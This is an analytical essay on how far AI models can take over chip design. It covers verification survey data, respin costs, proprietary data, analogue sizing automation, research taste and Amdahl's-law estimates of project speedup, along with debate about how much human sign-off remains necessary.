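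The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, runs with the Wilson Research Group. The latest round had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips for manufacture and the rest on FPGAs, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Only 5% of the chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first chips made were fit for production without a respin. Foster's Siemens blog post on the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that the figure was 14.4% in 2024. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people.

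| | Earlier surveys | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-silicon success | About 30% historically, then 24% | 14% | 5% |
| Projects behind schedule | About two-thirds | 75% | "Most" |

In the 2026 survey, verification took roughly half of project time. Foster gives a higher figure, 60 to 70%, in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), but for engineering effort. Dally, in his interview with Tom's Hardware, calls design verification the "long pole", the task that holds up the rest of the project. Nvidia wants to use AI to verify designs faster, but it still relies on emulation and experiments because AI can't yet do all the checking.

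The long-term trend is less certain than the table suggests. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that from 2024 the company recruited participants through a sample provider instead of industry lists, so part of the drop from 24% to 14% may come from asking different people. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes recruitment from industry lists for the 2024 survey. The change in recruitment doesn't affect the drop from 14% to 5%, but many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Foster stresses that the survey doesn't show what caused the decline.

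Adding staff hasn't prevented it. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports from an earlier round that the number of verification engineers grew by 144% between 2014 and 2022, compared with 50% for design engineers. Design engineers also spent about half their time on verification.

These figures are good evidence that the tools miss a lot, but they don't clearly favour human judgement, because people presumably approved nearly all of the designs that then needed a respin. People also cause some of the faults. Frank Schirrmeister of the tool maker Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that the 2024 survey traced 70% of respins to design errors due to changes in the specification. He attributed these errors to somebody misunderstanding the specification.

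Experience seems to help. Foster writes that the decline is worst among "system companies", such as carmakers and cloud providers that used to buy chips and now design their own. He doesn't give separate success rates for them, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from experience and how much from the chips they attempt.

### What a second attempt costs

A respin needs new masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a full set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90- to 45-nanometre processes, over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3. Some repairs need only part of a set. A reader commented on SemiAnalysis that changes to the metal wiring are cheaper and quicker, because factories often hold back wafers with finished transistors, but that repairing the transistor layers on an advanced process costs nearly as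 much as a new set. Some faults need no new masks, as Meta's firmware update showed.

For comparison, the research firm IBS estimates that verifying a new chip, apparently at 2 nanometres, costs $154 million, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. Next to that, a new mask set is expensive but affordable, and the lost months may be worse. Foster says a single respin on the newest processes can wipe out a whole product cycle.

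Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Schirrmeister, so a failure of first silicon isn't always a surprise. A company that budgets for respins is partly relying on fabrication to test its designs. This is easier on older processes, where masks cost much less.

High costs make good judgement more valuable. Suppose a respin would cost $40 million in masks and $100 million in delayed sales. A reviewer who lowers the probability of a respin from 60% to 50% saves the company $14 million on average. The saving is the same whether the reviewer is an engineer or an AI model, so high costs favour the engineer only if the engineer is the better reviewer.

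### Secret designs and unwritten knowledge

Engineers may be better reviewers because they have seen designs that AI models haven't. Zalcberg counts fewer than 7,000 public GitHub repositories tagged as Verilog or SystemVerilog, out of 518 million repositories in total. Companies keep their production RTL private, along with much of what they know about using commercial EDA tools. Amit Chaurasiya, a verification manager at Qualcomm, says in Electronics For You's *Why AI Cannot Take the Blame for a $100 Million Chip Failure* that AI can write SystemVerilog that compiles, but that reasoning about an architecture and judging what has gone wrong are very different skills.

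Some knowledge isn't written down. Foster describes a kind of "muscle memory" that chip firms have built up over decades about which rare situations make projects fail and how to test for them. *What the Architect Owns* gives the examples of a packaging engineer who knows that a certain way of splitting a chip will break its power delivery, and a compiler specialist who knows that the compiler can't handle a proposed arrangement of matrices. A good engineer finds these people and asks them. An AI agent that lacks this information may produce a design that scores well but can't work.

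Nvidia has addressed the problem of secrecy by training models on its own confidential documents. It built ChipNeMo and a related model, BugNeMo, by further training a general language model on internal material, including the RTL and architecture specifications of every GPU it had designed. Dally says that junior designers can now ask ChipNeMo, which he calls "a very patient mentor", how a hardware block works instead of interrupting a senior colleague.

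Explaining an existing GPU is easier than judging a new one, though, and Dally doesn't claim that ChipNeMo can evaluate new designs. RTL and specifications record what Nvidia built. They probably contain much less about which ideas the company rejected and why, which is what a reviewer of a new architecture would most like to know.

AI laboratories that design chips are well placed to go further. OpenAI now has the RTL, test results and laboratory measurements from Jalapeño, and the people who train its models work for the same company. But Jalapeño is only one chip, and some of what engineers learned from the project must have stayed with Broadcom. Google has a longer record, with several generations of TPUs as well as its own language models. A start-up with neither has to rely on public code or its customers' files. Even so, VerCore and VerTQ suggest that the shortage of public Verilog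 is less of an obstacle than it seemed, at least for small designs.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to collect, but much of it could be written down. Somebody could record the compiler's limits and the packaging engineer's warning once, and an agent could then apply them to every later design. Zalcberg says one team he knows made years of design reviews and post-mortems searchable by AI, and that new engineers settled in much faster as a result. Projects run by agents should also leave fuller records than those run by people, because software can log every failed attempt.

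So Nvidia and Google have largely solved the problem of secrecy, but other companies still have it. The remaining advantage of experienced people is a sense of which of many possible problems deserve attention. Nobody seems to have tested how well a model trained on a company's whole history would do at this.

### The test case of analogue circuits

Human experience seems likely to remain important in analogue design. A digital circuit only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but an analogue circuit, such as an amplifier or a voltage regulator, works with continuously varying signals. A small change in one transistor can alter the whole circuit's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Engineers first decide how the components connect (the topology) and then how large each transistor should be.

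Yu, Torbunov and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSIZER*, agree that analogue design still relies heavily on experts, and try to automate the sizing. Their system, AutoSizer, takes a finished topology and targets. Language models identify each transistor's function and select which sizes to vary. Conventional search programs then test different values in a circuit simulator. If the search stalls or no design meets the targets, the language models change the ranges or let more variables change, and the search starts again.

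In one example, an amplifier has four groups of transistors, each with nine possible widths, which gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. AutoSizer fixed the width it rated least important and chose a few values for each of the others. This left 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations for the first round. An experienced designer might narrow the problem in much the same way.

The score divides each quantity by its target or limit, then multiplies the ratios that should be high and divides by those that should be low. A design with 1.1 times the required gain, 1.2 times the required bandwidth and 0.8 times the permitted power meets every target and scores 1.1 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.65. People still choose the targets, and the formula gives a 10% improvement in gain the same weight as a 10% improvement in bandwidth, though a customer may value them differently.

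Yu and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of 24 circuits, AutoSizer found better designs and met the targets more often than both conventional optimisers and earlier language-model agents. They don't compare it with human designers. The circuits use SKY130, an old but openly documented process. The scores come from simulation, so the study leaves out the layout and manufacture of the finished circuits.

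Even with those limits, the result counts against treating analogue design as work only humans can do. Sizing depended on skilled intuition, but it could be automated because the circuit simulator was a good enough evaluator. Other researchers have begun to automate the choice of topology as well. The result supports the evaluator argument, which explains why sizing was automated first. The argument from experience is weaker, because a general language model supplied some of the intuition that people had expected to need from an expert.

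### Who answers for the chip?

A company may want a person to approve a design even if an AI model judges designs better. Chaurasiya describes a "sign off paradox" in which engineers depend more and more on AI but remain responsible if a chip fails. He compares them to the driver of a car with driver assistance, who is still responsible for an accident. He also predicts that no AI company will ever accept responsibility for faulty silicon. This is a prediction about contracts, however, and a supplier that trusted its tools enough could offer a guarantee.

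*What the Architect Owns* supports human sign-off with a case from medicine. Researchers claimed to have found genetic patterns that predicted which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. Two outside statisticians discovered that the work rested on mislabelled data, but they had no power to stop it, and by the time others listened, 117 patients had joined trials. The lesson for chips is that somebody independent must be able to halt a project before tape-out. The case is a good argument for independence, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be human, and a person who approves whatever the model recommends provides no independent check.

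Patents raise a similar issue. In Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*, Domenic Forte, who studies chip security at the University of Florida, warns that AI could unintentionally spread a copied design across thousands of chips. There are only so many good ways to build a common circuit, so an AI asked for the fastest adder is likely to produce one that somebody has already published. ArchAgent's search similarly started from Mockingjay and ended close to SHiP.

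Engineers can usually explain where their ideas came from, but an AI model's output may have no traceable source. Existing tools recognise close copies, but rewriting the code or running it through synthesis can hide the resemblance. Forte suggests that owners could deposit encrypted designs in a shared repository, where trusted agents would check new hardware for overlaps. If that worked, software would do most of the checking. A company would still need a person to decide whether to license the design, change it or risk a lawsuit.

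Simon Moore, a computer engineer at Cambridge, told Tom's Hardware that most manufacturers are willing to let AI generate and run tests but refuse to let it make architectural decisions, which are much harder to undo. This caution keeps people central for now, because it leaves them the choices that distinguish a new chip from its predecessors. Signing off on a design at tape-out does much less to keep them central, because a manager who approved an architecture conceived by an AI model would be accountable for the innovation without having led it.

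### Which premises will outlast today's tools?

People and software will always need an evaluator, because neither can know that a design is better without some way of comparing it. New physics and new uses will keep raising questions that no existing data can answer. Some errors will always appear only in manufactured chips, although faster emulation and better models should reduce their number. The cost of a respin depends more on factories than on design tools, and it has been rising at the leading edge.

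Secrecy depends on who owns the data, and accountability on laws and contracts. Neither would necessarily change if AI models became much more capable.

The premise most vulnerable to progress in AI is that experienced people are the best judges. Companies have only begun to test it. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) finds that 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. Its definition of AI includes older machine learning, so the 82.8% doesn't mean that most teams use agents. The main obstacles participants name are connecting AI to existing tools, the quality of their data, and trust. In July, Siemens (2026) announced agents that continually check their own decisions against physics-based design tools. If they work as advertised, they will take over more of the checking that has a clear answer,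 leaving people the cases that the tools can't resolve.

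## Who decides what is worth designing

A company can't use verification tools to determine whether a chip is worth designing. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick, before the results are in, problems and approaches that will prove worthwhile. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a problem) from tactical taste (choosing how to approach it). Meta made a strategic choice when it decided to build an accelerator for recommendation models, and a tactical one when it decided to back the accelerator with cheap memory.

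Taste matters more for chips than for software because mistakes last longer. Developers can withdraw an unpopular feature in the next release. A chip team settles its architecture a year or more before the first chips arrive, and customers then use the chips for years, partly to run programs that didn't exist when the team made its choices. The long wait also makes taste hard to learn. An architect who completes a new chip every three years sees how about ten designs turn out in a thirty-year career.

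### The bet on smaller numbers

The move to low-precision arithmetic is an example of what architects have to judge. In 2012, Nvidia's K20X GPU calculated with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, lists the energy this arithmetic uses in a 45-nanometre process. Multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and adding the result to a running total takes 0.9, which makes 4.6. With 8-bit integers, the multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and the addition (to a 32-bit total) takes 0.1, which makes 0.3, about a fifteenth as much. Each stored number also needs a quarter of the memory.

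Using fewer bits increases rounding error. If a format has only the whole numbers from 1 to 15, a value of 1.5 has to become 1 or 2, which is an error of 33%. In a 4-bit logarithmic format, each number is about 1.19 times the one before, so rounding is never off by more than 9%. Multiplying logarithmic numbers also takes little circuitry, because it only requires adding their exponents. Adding them is harder, because the circuit has to convert them to ordinary numbers first.

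An engineer could work all of this out in an afternoon. It was much harder to know whether neural networks would still give good answers after their numbers were rounded to 8-bit integers. Engineers could test existing networks, but the chip would be used to run later ones. The 8-bit integers also made Google's first TPU unsuitable for training.

Companies can make such bets safer with small experiments. Nvidia built a test chip of 0.153 square millimetres that gave each short group of 4-bit numbers its own scale factor. Dally reports that the chip ran BERT, an older language model, with negligible loss of accuracy and at up to 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the figure for Nvidia's H100 GPU.

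Even so, experts with good taste can't be sure which format will win. In the same talk, Dally promoted logarithmic numbers for having the lowest worst-case error for a given number of bits. A later version of his breakdown of Nvidia's gains, in slides from the National Academies, lists 4-bit floating point among the formats responsible, but no logarithmic format. Logarithmic numbers may still be adopted later.

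### What comes from outside the design space

The argument for having people decide what to design is that the choice depends on goals, trade-offs and predictions of demand, which a search through possible designs does not supply. The goals can change even when the possible designs do not. Stuart Oberman, who runs GPU hardware engineering at Nvidia, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Growing Impact On Chip Design And EDA Tools* that designers for big data centres now talk about performance per gigawatt instead of performance per area. A search that still rewarded small chips would optimise for the old goal.

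Dally described a trade-off between bandwidth and delay at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Nvidia is experimenting with simpler network routers that carry 200 gigabits per second instead of 400 but pass each message on in under 50 nanoseconds. Dally thinks this could let fairly large models produce 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. People can't read that fast, so the design makes sense only if someone will pay for the speed, perhaps to run AI agents, and simulating the router won't show whether anyone will.

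This argument shows that information has to come from outside, but a person needn't supply it. People will set the ultimate goal for as long as they own chip companies. But the step from "sell more chips" to "halve the router's bandwidth" is a forecast, and an AI model with access to sales figures, research papers and customers' requests could make one too. People currently have an advantage because customers tell them their plans in private, but people also make poor forecasts fairly often, as Meta's experience with language models shows.

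### Is architecture a search problem?

Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, of Nvidia and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) that people are poorly suited to most of this work. Discovering architectures, he says, means searching an enormous space under well-defined constraints, which software can do far faster. A simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has 2²⁰ × 10³⁰ possible designs, or about 10³⁶ (he gives 10³⁹). He writes that companies cover the settings well with simulations, but each explores only 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation.

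Sankaralingam proposes an "idea factory" that would screen 10,000 candidate designs a week and send one or two towards manufacture. At about half a million candidates a year, it too would cover almost none of the 10³⁶ designs in the space, so the size of the space is a weaker argument than it looks. Whoever does the searching, the result depends on which designs they choose to consider, which is again a matter of taste.

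Sankaralingam's historical evidence is better. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, in the prefill phase, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the decode phase it writes one token at a time, and the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so hardware that is well balanced for prefill is badly balanced for decode. He cites an estimate that a mixture of two kinds of hardware could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput, yet the major chip companies kept shipping one kind for both phases. He blames incentives rather than lack of talent. Academic researchers wanted novel mechanisms to publish and had no data from deployed systems. Companies had the data, but they also had multi-year schedules and good commercial reasons to sell a single product.

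This is hindsight, and human researchers eventually identified the split in a 2024 paper called Splitwise. A fairer test would give a model only documents from before 2022 and see whether it proposed the idea.

Sankaralingam ran a different test, on whether language models can invent mechanisms. His system, Gauntlet, used Claude Opus 4.5 to read the first three pages of each of 95 recent architecture papers, extract the problem without the solution, and generate five proposals for solving it. A language model then compared each proposal with the full paper. It classified 232 of the 475 proposals as matching the paper's mechanism, 239 as different but viable, and 2 as flawed.

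In those figures, "viable" means that a language model approved the proposal after reading it, so the result doesn't show that the mechanism would make a chip faster. Another passage of the paper reports 165 runs with 32% exact matches, compared with 49% here. According to the introduction, the paper will also present evidence of architectures two to three times better than human baselines, but the experiments section reports none.

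More importantly, people had already chosen the problems. When a successful paper sets out its problem, somebody has already decided that it is worth solving and can probably be solved. Sankaralingam more or less agrees, concluding that solutions are now plentiful and that formulating problems is the scarce skill. He wants to automate that too. Gauntlet generates new problems by, for example, trying to predict which bottleneck will appear once the present one is gone. But he doesn't report whether the new problems were any good. Evidence that they were would be the strongest result against the designers who expect to stay central.

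He replies to the argument from forecasting that architects tend to design for past programs anyway, so they should react faster instead of trying to predict better. If designing a chip took weeks, a team could tune it for programs that are already running. This would help, but it only shortens the forecast. If a chip takes three years to design and make and then runs for four years, its architects have to look seven years ahead. If they cut the three years to six months, they still have to look four and a half years ahead.

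Sankaralingam qualifies his argument in ways that bring him closer to his opponents than his paper's title suggests. He wants people to keep oversight of major decisions such as whether to tape out. He accepts that his first chips would lack field data, making predictions about them less accurate, and that quantum or brain-like computing may need physical insights that software can't get from reasoning about digital logic. His boldest prediction, that within two years human architects will be as outmatched as human chess players are by engines, covers only purely human-driven research. He gives a 65% chance that someone will publish an automated design with a novel architecture within two years, and 50% that a major chip company will replace its traditional architecture teams with groups that build automated systems. In Computer Architecture Today, he calls his position a hypothesis that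 other researchers still need to stress-test.

### Engineers who doubt that people will stay in the loop

Some engineers in the industry go further. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design* records a panel at a conference run by the tool maker Synopsys. Sridhar Boinapally of Intel said AI might take over all of chip design, and he was "not so sure" a human would need to be in control to check the results. He pointed out that companies trust people with verification even though people make a lot of errors. Alex Starr of AMD expected full autonomy, with several agents checking what a person would have looked at, to avoid relying on a single model.

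Both men allowed for some human role. Boinapally spoke of having fewer people at the highest level, and Starr said that today's coding agents were still a step short of a system that companies could depend on. Starr also thought that teams with identical tools would get very different results, depending on how well they understood AI. Boinapally compared this to Hollywood, where everyone uses the same cameras to make different films. The comparison lends some support to the case for people, since filmmakers still choose the script.

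Other panellists were more cautious. Thomas Andersen of Synopsys expected a person to be in control "for quite some time" and compared unsupervised chip design to AI-generated pictures of hands with six fingers. He said that Synopsys trains its agents on experts' descriptions of their own methods, and that no system yet discovers better methods by itself. He wouldn't predict whether that would change. Silvian Goldenberg of Microsoft wanted people to keep control from the first day to tape-out because errors are so expensive.

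Most of this disagreement is about checking and running the design flow. Boinapally makes a good point about human error, but it concerns verification, where there is a specification to check against. The panel said much less about who would write the specification, and an autonomous flow could still start from one written by a human, as Redwood's did.

### How much progress came from rare ideas?

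AI could take over most of the progress in chips without taste or originality if that progress comes mainly from steady refinement, but those qualities are the bottleneck if it comes mainly from occasional brilliant ideas. Some of the best evidence comes from Dally's talk, which divides a roughly thousandfold gain in the inference performance of a single Nvidia GPU between 2012 and 2023 into four factors (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000). Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, published on Nvidia's own site, gives the same breakdown. The factors are easier to compare when counted in doublings, and a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings.

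| Factor | Gain | Doublings | What changed | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 4.0 | From 32-bit numbers to 16 and 8 bits | New mechanisms in a known component, along a known direction |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 3.6 | One instruction does a small matrix multiplication | New mechanisms in a known component, close to a new architecture |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 1.3 | From 28 to 5 nanometres | New device technology, from outside the design team |
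| Sparsity | 2 times | 1.0 | The chip skips half the weights if they are zero in the right pattern | New mechanism in a known component |

The complex instructions show how valuable a simple idea can be. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its inputs. The arithmetic in an ordinary 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the useful work. An instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead, so the overhead falls to about a quarter of the useful work. The instructions that Meta added to its accelerator use the same principle.

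So over eight of the ten doublings came from new mechanisms within a GPU, and none came from replacing the GPU with something else. Better layout isn't listed separately. This partly supports and partly undermines the designers' claim, because radically new architectures contributed little to this gain, but so did the kind of optimisation that AI already does well. ArchAgent has invented mechanisms too, but its best one made a processor about 5% faster, far short of a 12.5-fold gain.

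The split depends on how one counts. The Next Platform attributes a factof about 100 to architecture and only 4 to precision, because the numbers shrank from 32 bits to 8. Dally's 16 may reflect the energy used by multipliers, which rises roughly with the square of the number of bits. His energy table gives 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, a ratio of about 16. The total is also a peak rate, and its last doubling comes from the kind of sparsity feature that Meta hardly uses.

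The breakdown also leaves out the bets that failed, so it understates how much judgement went into the gains. Nvidia could have pursued several other directions during the years it spent moving from 32 to 16 to 8 bits, even though that progression looks obvious in hindsight.

More recent progress looks less inventive. The slides from the National Academies extend the series to Nvidia's B200, which brings the gain to 5,000 times in 12 years. The extra factor of five came from halving the number of bits per number again (2 times), using twice as much silicon (2 times) and moving to a somewhat better process (1.2 times). The gain from complex instructions stayed at 12.5 times.

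### Can progress do without radical ideas?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about AI research in *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. Researchers occasionally have a paradigm-shifting idea, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but mostly they take a system that works, scale part of it up, fix what breaks and scale it up again. AI models are already good at much of that work, so Clark concludes that they could advance the field on their own, though more slowly than if they also had original insights. This is part of why he thinks AI will more likely than not be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

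He acknowledges that writing fast code for GPUs, one of his examples, is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the result. He also concedes that mathematics and computer science, where models have produced some new results, may be exceptions. And he finds it a slightly bad sign that people still cite Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo ten years earlier, as the classic example of machine insight.

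Part of the argument also applies to hardware. The step from H100 to B200 fits Clark's description well, because Nvidia used smaller number formats and a bigger chip, then presumably fixed whatever broke. An AI system that was good at fixing such problems could have done a lot of that work without being original.

AI developers can keep scaling up as long as they can get more computers and data, but chip designers have less room to keep using the methods that have worked so far. Nvidia has halved the bits it uses for each number three times, from 32 to 4, and can do so only twice more before reaching a single bit. The largest single pieces of silicon are close to the maximum size that factories can print. Sankaralingam puts the gain from moving from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing at no more than 2.9 times for the models that matter most. Once these sources of improvement run low,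 chip designers will need other kinds of ideas, such as stacking memory directly on top of the processor, which Dally says Nvidia is exploring.

Seeing what breaks is also harder, because chip simulations are slow and can't show whether customers will want a chip without high-bandwidth memory. Clark's argument therefore works better for the next version of an existing chip than for a new kind of chip.

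### What tests of AI taste have found

Direct evidence on AI taste comes almost entirely from AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and scored one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

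The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, and their first ideas resembled the original authors' own, but they failed in deciding what to do with those ideas. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests and then stuck with less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

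Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had a similar result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI, too, still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share is weak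 evidence that the agents have poor taste, however, because plans are short compared with code and researchers may not have asked for them.

Neither source shows much about chips. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the research questions, so they tested tactical taste, not strategic taste. OpenAI describes how its researchers currently divide the work, not what would happen if agents set the priorities. No agent in either case had to choose a workload years ahead or commit millions of dollars to one attempt. Giving up too early might even do less harm in chip design, where a missed opportunity may be a smaller loss than a tape-out wasted on a bad idea.

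*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger study, tested the choice of research ideas more directly. It compared over 90,000 proposals from language-model agents with the research people went on to do in four areas of computing, including machine learning systems. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and making the groups of agents up to 17 times larger didn't close the gap. They were better at finding the directions people would work on than at turning those directions into the specific approaches people would pursue. But the study uses human choices as its standard, so an agent with better but unusual taste would also score badly.

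Taste may be trainable where there is a record of what worked. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models for a similar task on examples from public leaderboards. AI research produces many such pairs because teams try different ideas on the same benchmark.

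Chip design can match this only in part. A simulator could compare thousands of pairs of cache policies, so models may well learn to choose well among mechanisms of that kind. But companies almost never build two complete chips for the same purpose to find out which would sell better. A model learning to choose the right workload to design for would have to rely on a few dozen well-documented successes and failures, most of which involved different customers, factories and years.

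## How much the remaining human work slows a chip project

If people keep choosing workloads and architectures while AI models take over most of the other work, the project can't finish any sooner than people can make those choices. Computer architects know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share.

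### From human share to speedup

Let *h* be the human share of the original working time. AI does everything else *k* times as fast as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes *h* for the human part and (1 − *h*)/*k* for the rest, so:

speedup = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If people must do 20 weeks of a 100-week design project and AI does the other 80 weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 weeks, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the AI worked instantly, the 20 human weeks would remain, so the speedup can't exceed 5. If people must do 40 weeks of the work, the project takes 40 + 6 = 46 weeks, a speedup of about 2.2, and the limit is 2.5.

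Once the AI is this fast, reducing the human share of the work saves more time than speeding up the AI further. For the 28-week project, doubling the AI's speed would save another 4 weeks, while halving the human share would save 9.

Nobody seems to have measured *h* for a real chip project, but staffing figures give some idea of what it depends on. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) cites the 2024 round of the Siemens EDA and Wilson survey, in which chip projects had over 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers at their peak. The designers spent half their time on verification, so it took the equivalent of roughly 20 of the 26 engineers. If AI took over all of the verification and nothing else, the human share would be 6/26, or 23%, and the limit would be 4.3. If people still had to do half of the verification, the human share would be 62% and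 the limit would be 1.6.

### The months after tape-out

A finished design still has to be manufactured and tested. If, for example, design takes 18 months and everything afterwards takes 12, halving the design time cuts the project from 30 months to 21, a speedup of only 1.4 times. Instant design would still leave the other 12 months, for a speedup of 2.5 times.

If humans do 20% of the design work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, design takes 5 months instead of 18 and the whole project takes 17 months, a speedup of 1.8. With a human share of 40%, the speedup is 1.5. The human share makes less difference here than it did for design alone, because work in the factory and the laboratory now takes up most of the time.

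The made-up numbers are fairly realistic. The design time fits *Design Conductor*'s 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, if those months run to tape-out. For the time after tape-out, the electric-vehicle site Electrek gives 12 to 18 months to reach volume production of an AI chip for cars. Tesla's AI5 chip fits that range, with tape-out in April 2026 and volume production planned for mid-2027. Data-centre chips don't seem to be much quicker. Nvidia had its Rubin GPU in the factory in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, and Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives the second half of 2026 for the first systems, with a slight delay. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño after nine months and, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports, expected small deployments about a year later.

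| Months to tape-out | Months afterwards | Speedup if design time halves | Speedup with *h* = 0.2, *k* = 10 | Speedup with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 18 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 (Jalapeño) | about 12 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A team that already designs quickly, like OpenAI's, has the least to gain from designing more quickly still.

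Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, is more optimistic and calls a fall to one-third of today's timeline credible. The 30-month project would then take 10 months, less than the 12 it now spends after tape-out. A 48-month project would take 16, and if the 12 months after tape-out stayed the same, that would leave 4 months for design instead of 36. Even if AI did its part of the design ten times faster, the human share of the design work would have to drop to about 1%. Chen's forecast depends heavily on the expectation that rounds of hardware testing will also become smaller and cheaper.

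Factories can get faster too. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, gives 120 days as the typical production time for a 2-nanometre chip. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, though it doesn't plan mass production until 2027. Saving 70 days would speed up the original 30-month project by 8%. After AI has cut that project to 17 months, the same saving would speed it up by 16%. But factories also cause delays. Electrek reports that Tesla's next chip, AI6, slipped by about six months because too few of the chips from Samsung's new process worked.

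### When a hurried review costs more than it saves

The durations so far assume that the first silicon is good enough to sell. If *T* is the planned time, *p* the chance of a respin and *R* the time a respin takes, then:

expected time = *T* + *pR*

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that each revision of a chip, or respin, takes a few months. If a respin takes *R* = 5 months, four of them in the factory, then a 17-month project with a 50% chance of one respin takes 17 + 0.5 × 5 = 19.5 months on average.

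If the managers save a month by shortening the final human review, but the chance of a respin rises to 70%, the expected time is 16 + 3.5 = 19.5 months, the same as before. If the chance rises to 80%, the project takes half a month longer on average. Shortening the review delays the project on average when it raises *p* by more than the time saved divided by *R*, which is 1/5 here. It would be much safer if the factory could complete a respin in six weeks.

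The formula counts only one respin, so it underestimates the delay a hurried review can cause. Only 5% of the chip projects in the 2026 survey avoided a respin, so *p* is already about 0.95 and can rise by at most 0.05. By the formula, a hurried review would therefore add at most a quarter of a month, and every team should hurry. But Siemens reports that the overwhelming majority of projects in the survey needed several spins, and Intel had gone through 12 versions of its Sapphire Rapids processor by the time SemiAnalysis wrote about it.

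The average number of respins, *n*, is a better measure than *p*. By that measure, a careless review that saves a month breaks even if it causes one extra respin in every five projects. A review helps the schedule by preventing respins, and finding a fault doesn't always prevent one, because a single respin can repair many faults at once. A team that will have to respin anyway therefore loses little by leaving some harmless-looking problems to be found in the first silicon.

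This also suggests that AI could save the most time by preventing respins. In the 17-month project, an infinitely fast AI would save less than a month and a half, while avoiding one respin would save five months. In AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), Alex Starr similarly counts finding more problems earlier as part of speed. He says a test campaign can involve millions of simulations and leave thousands of problems to sort, and that agents can group similar problems so engineers resolve more in the same time. He gives no figures for how many respins this has prevented.

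### Working time is not calendar time

In Amdahl's law the human share of the work is fixed, but it could fall as models improve. OpenAI tested five of its models on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. In one task the models edited the existing code to make the processor faster. In the other they worked from written requirements and designed how the data moves and how the work is divided into stages. All five scored higher on the second task, which looks like a step towards models taking over microarchitecture as well as code. But people still wrote the requirements, and OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage may come from leaving out features the test programs didn't need.

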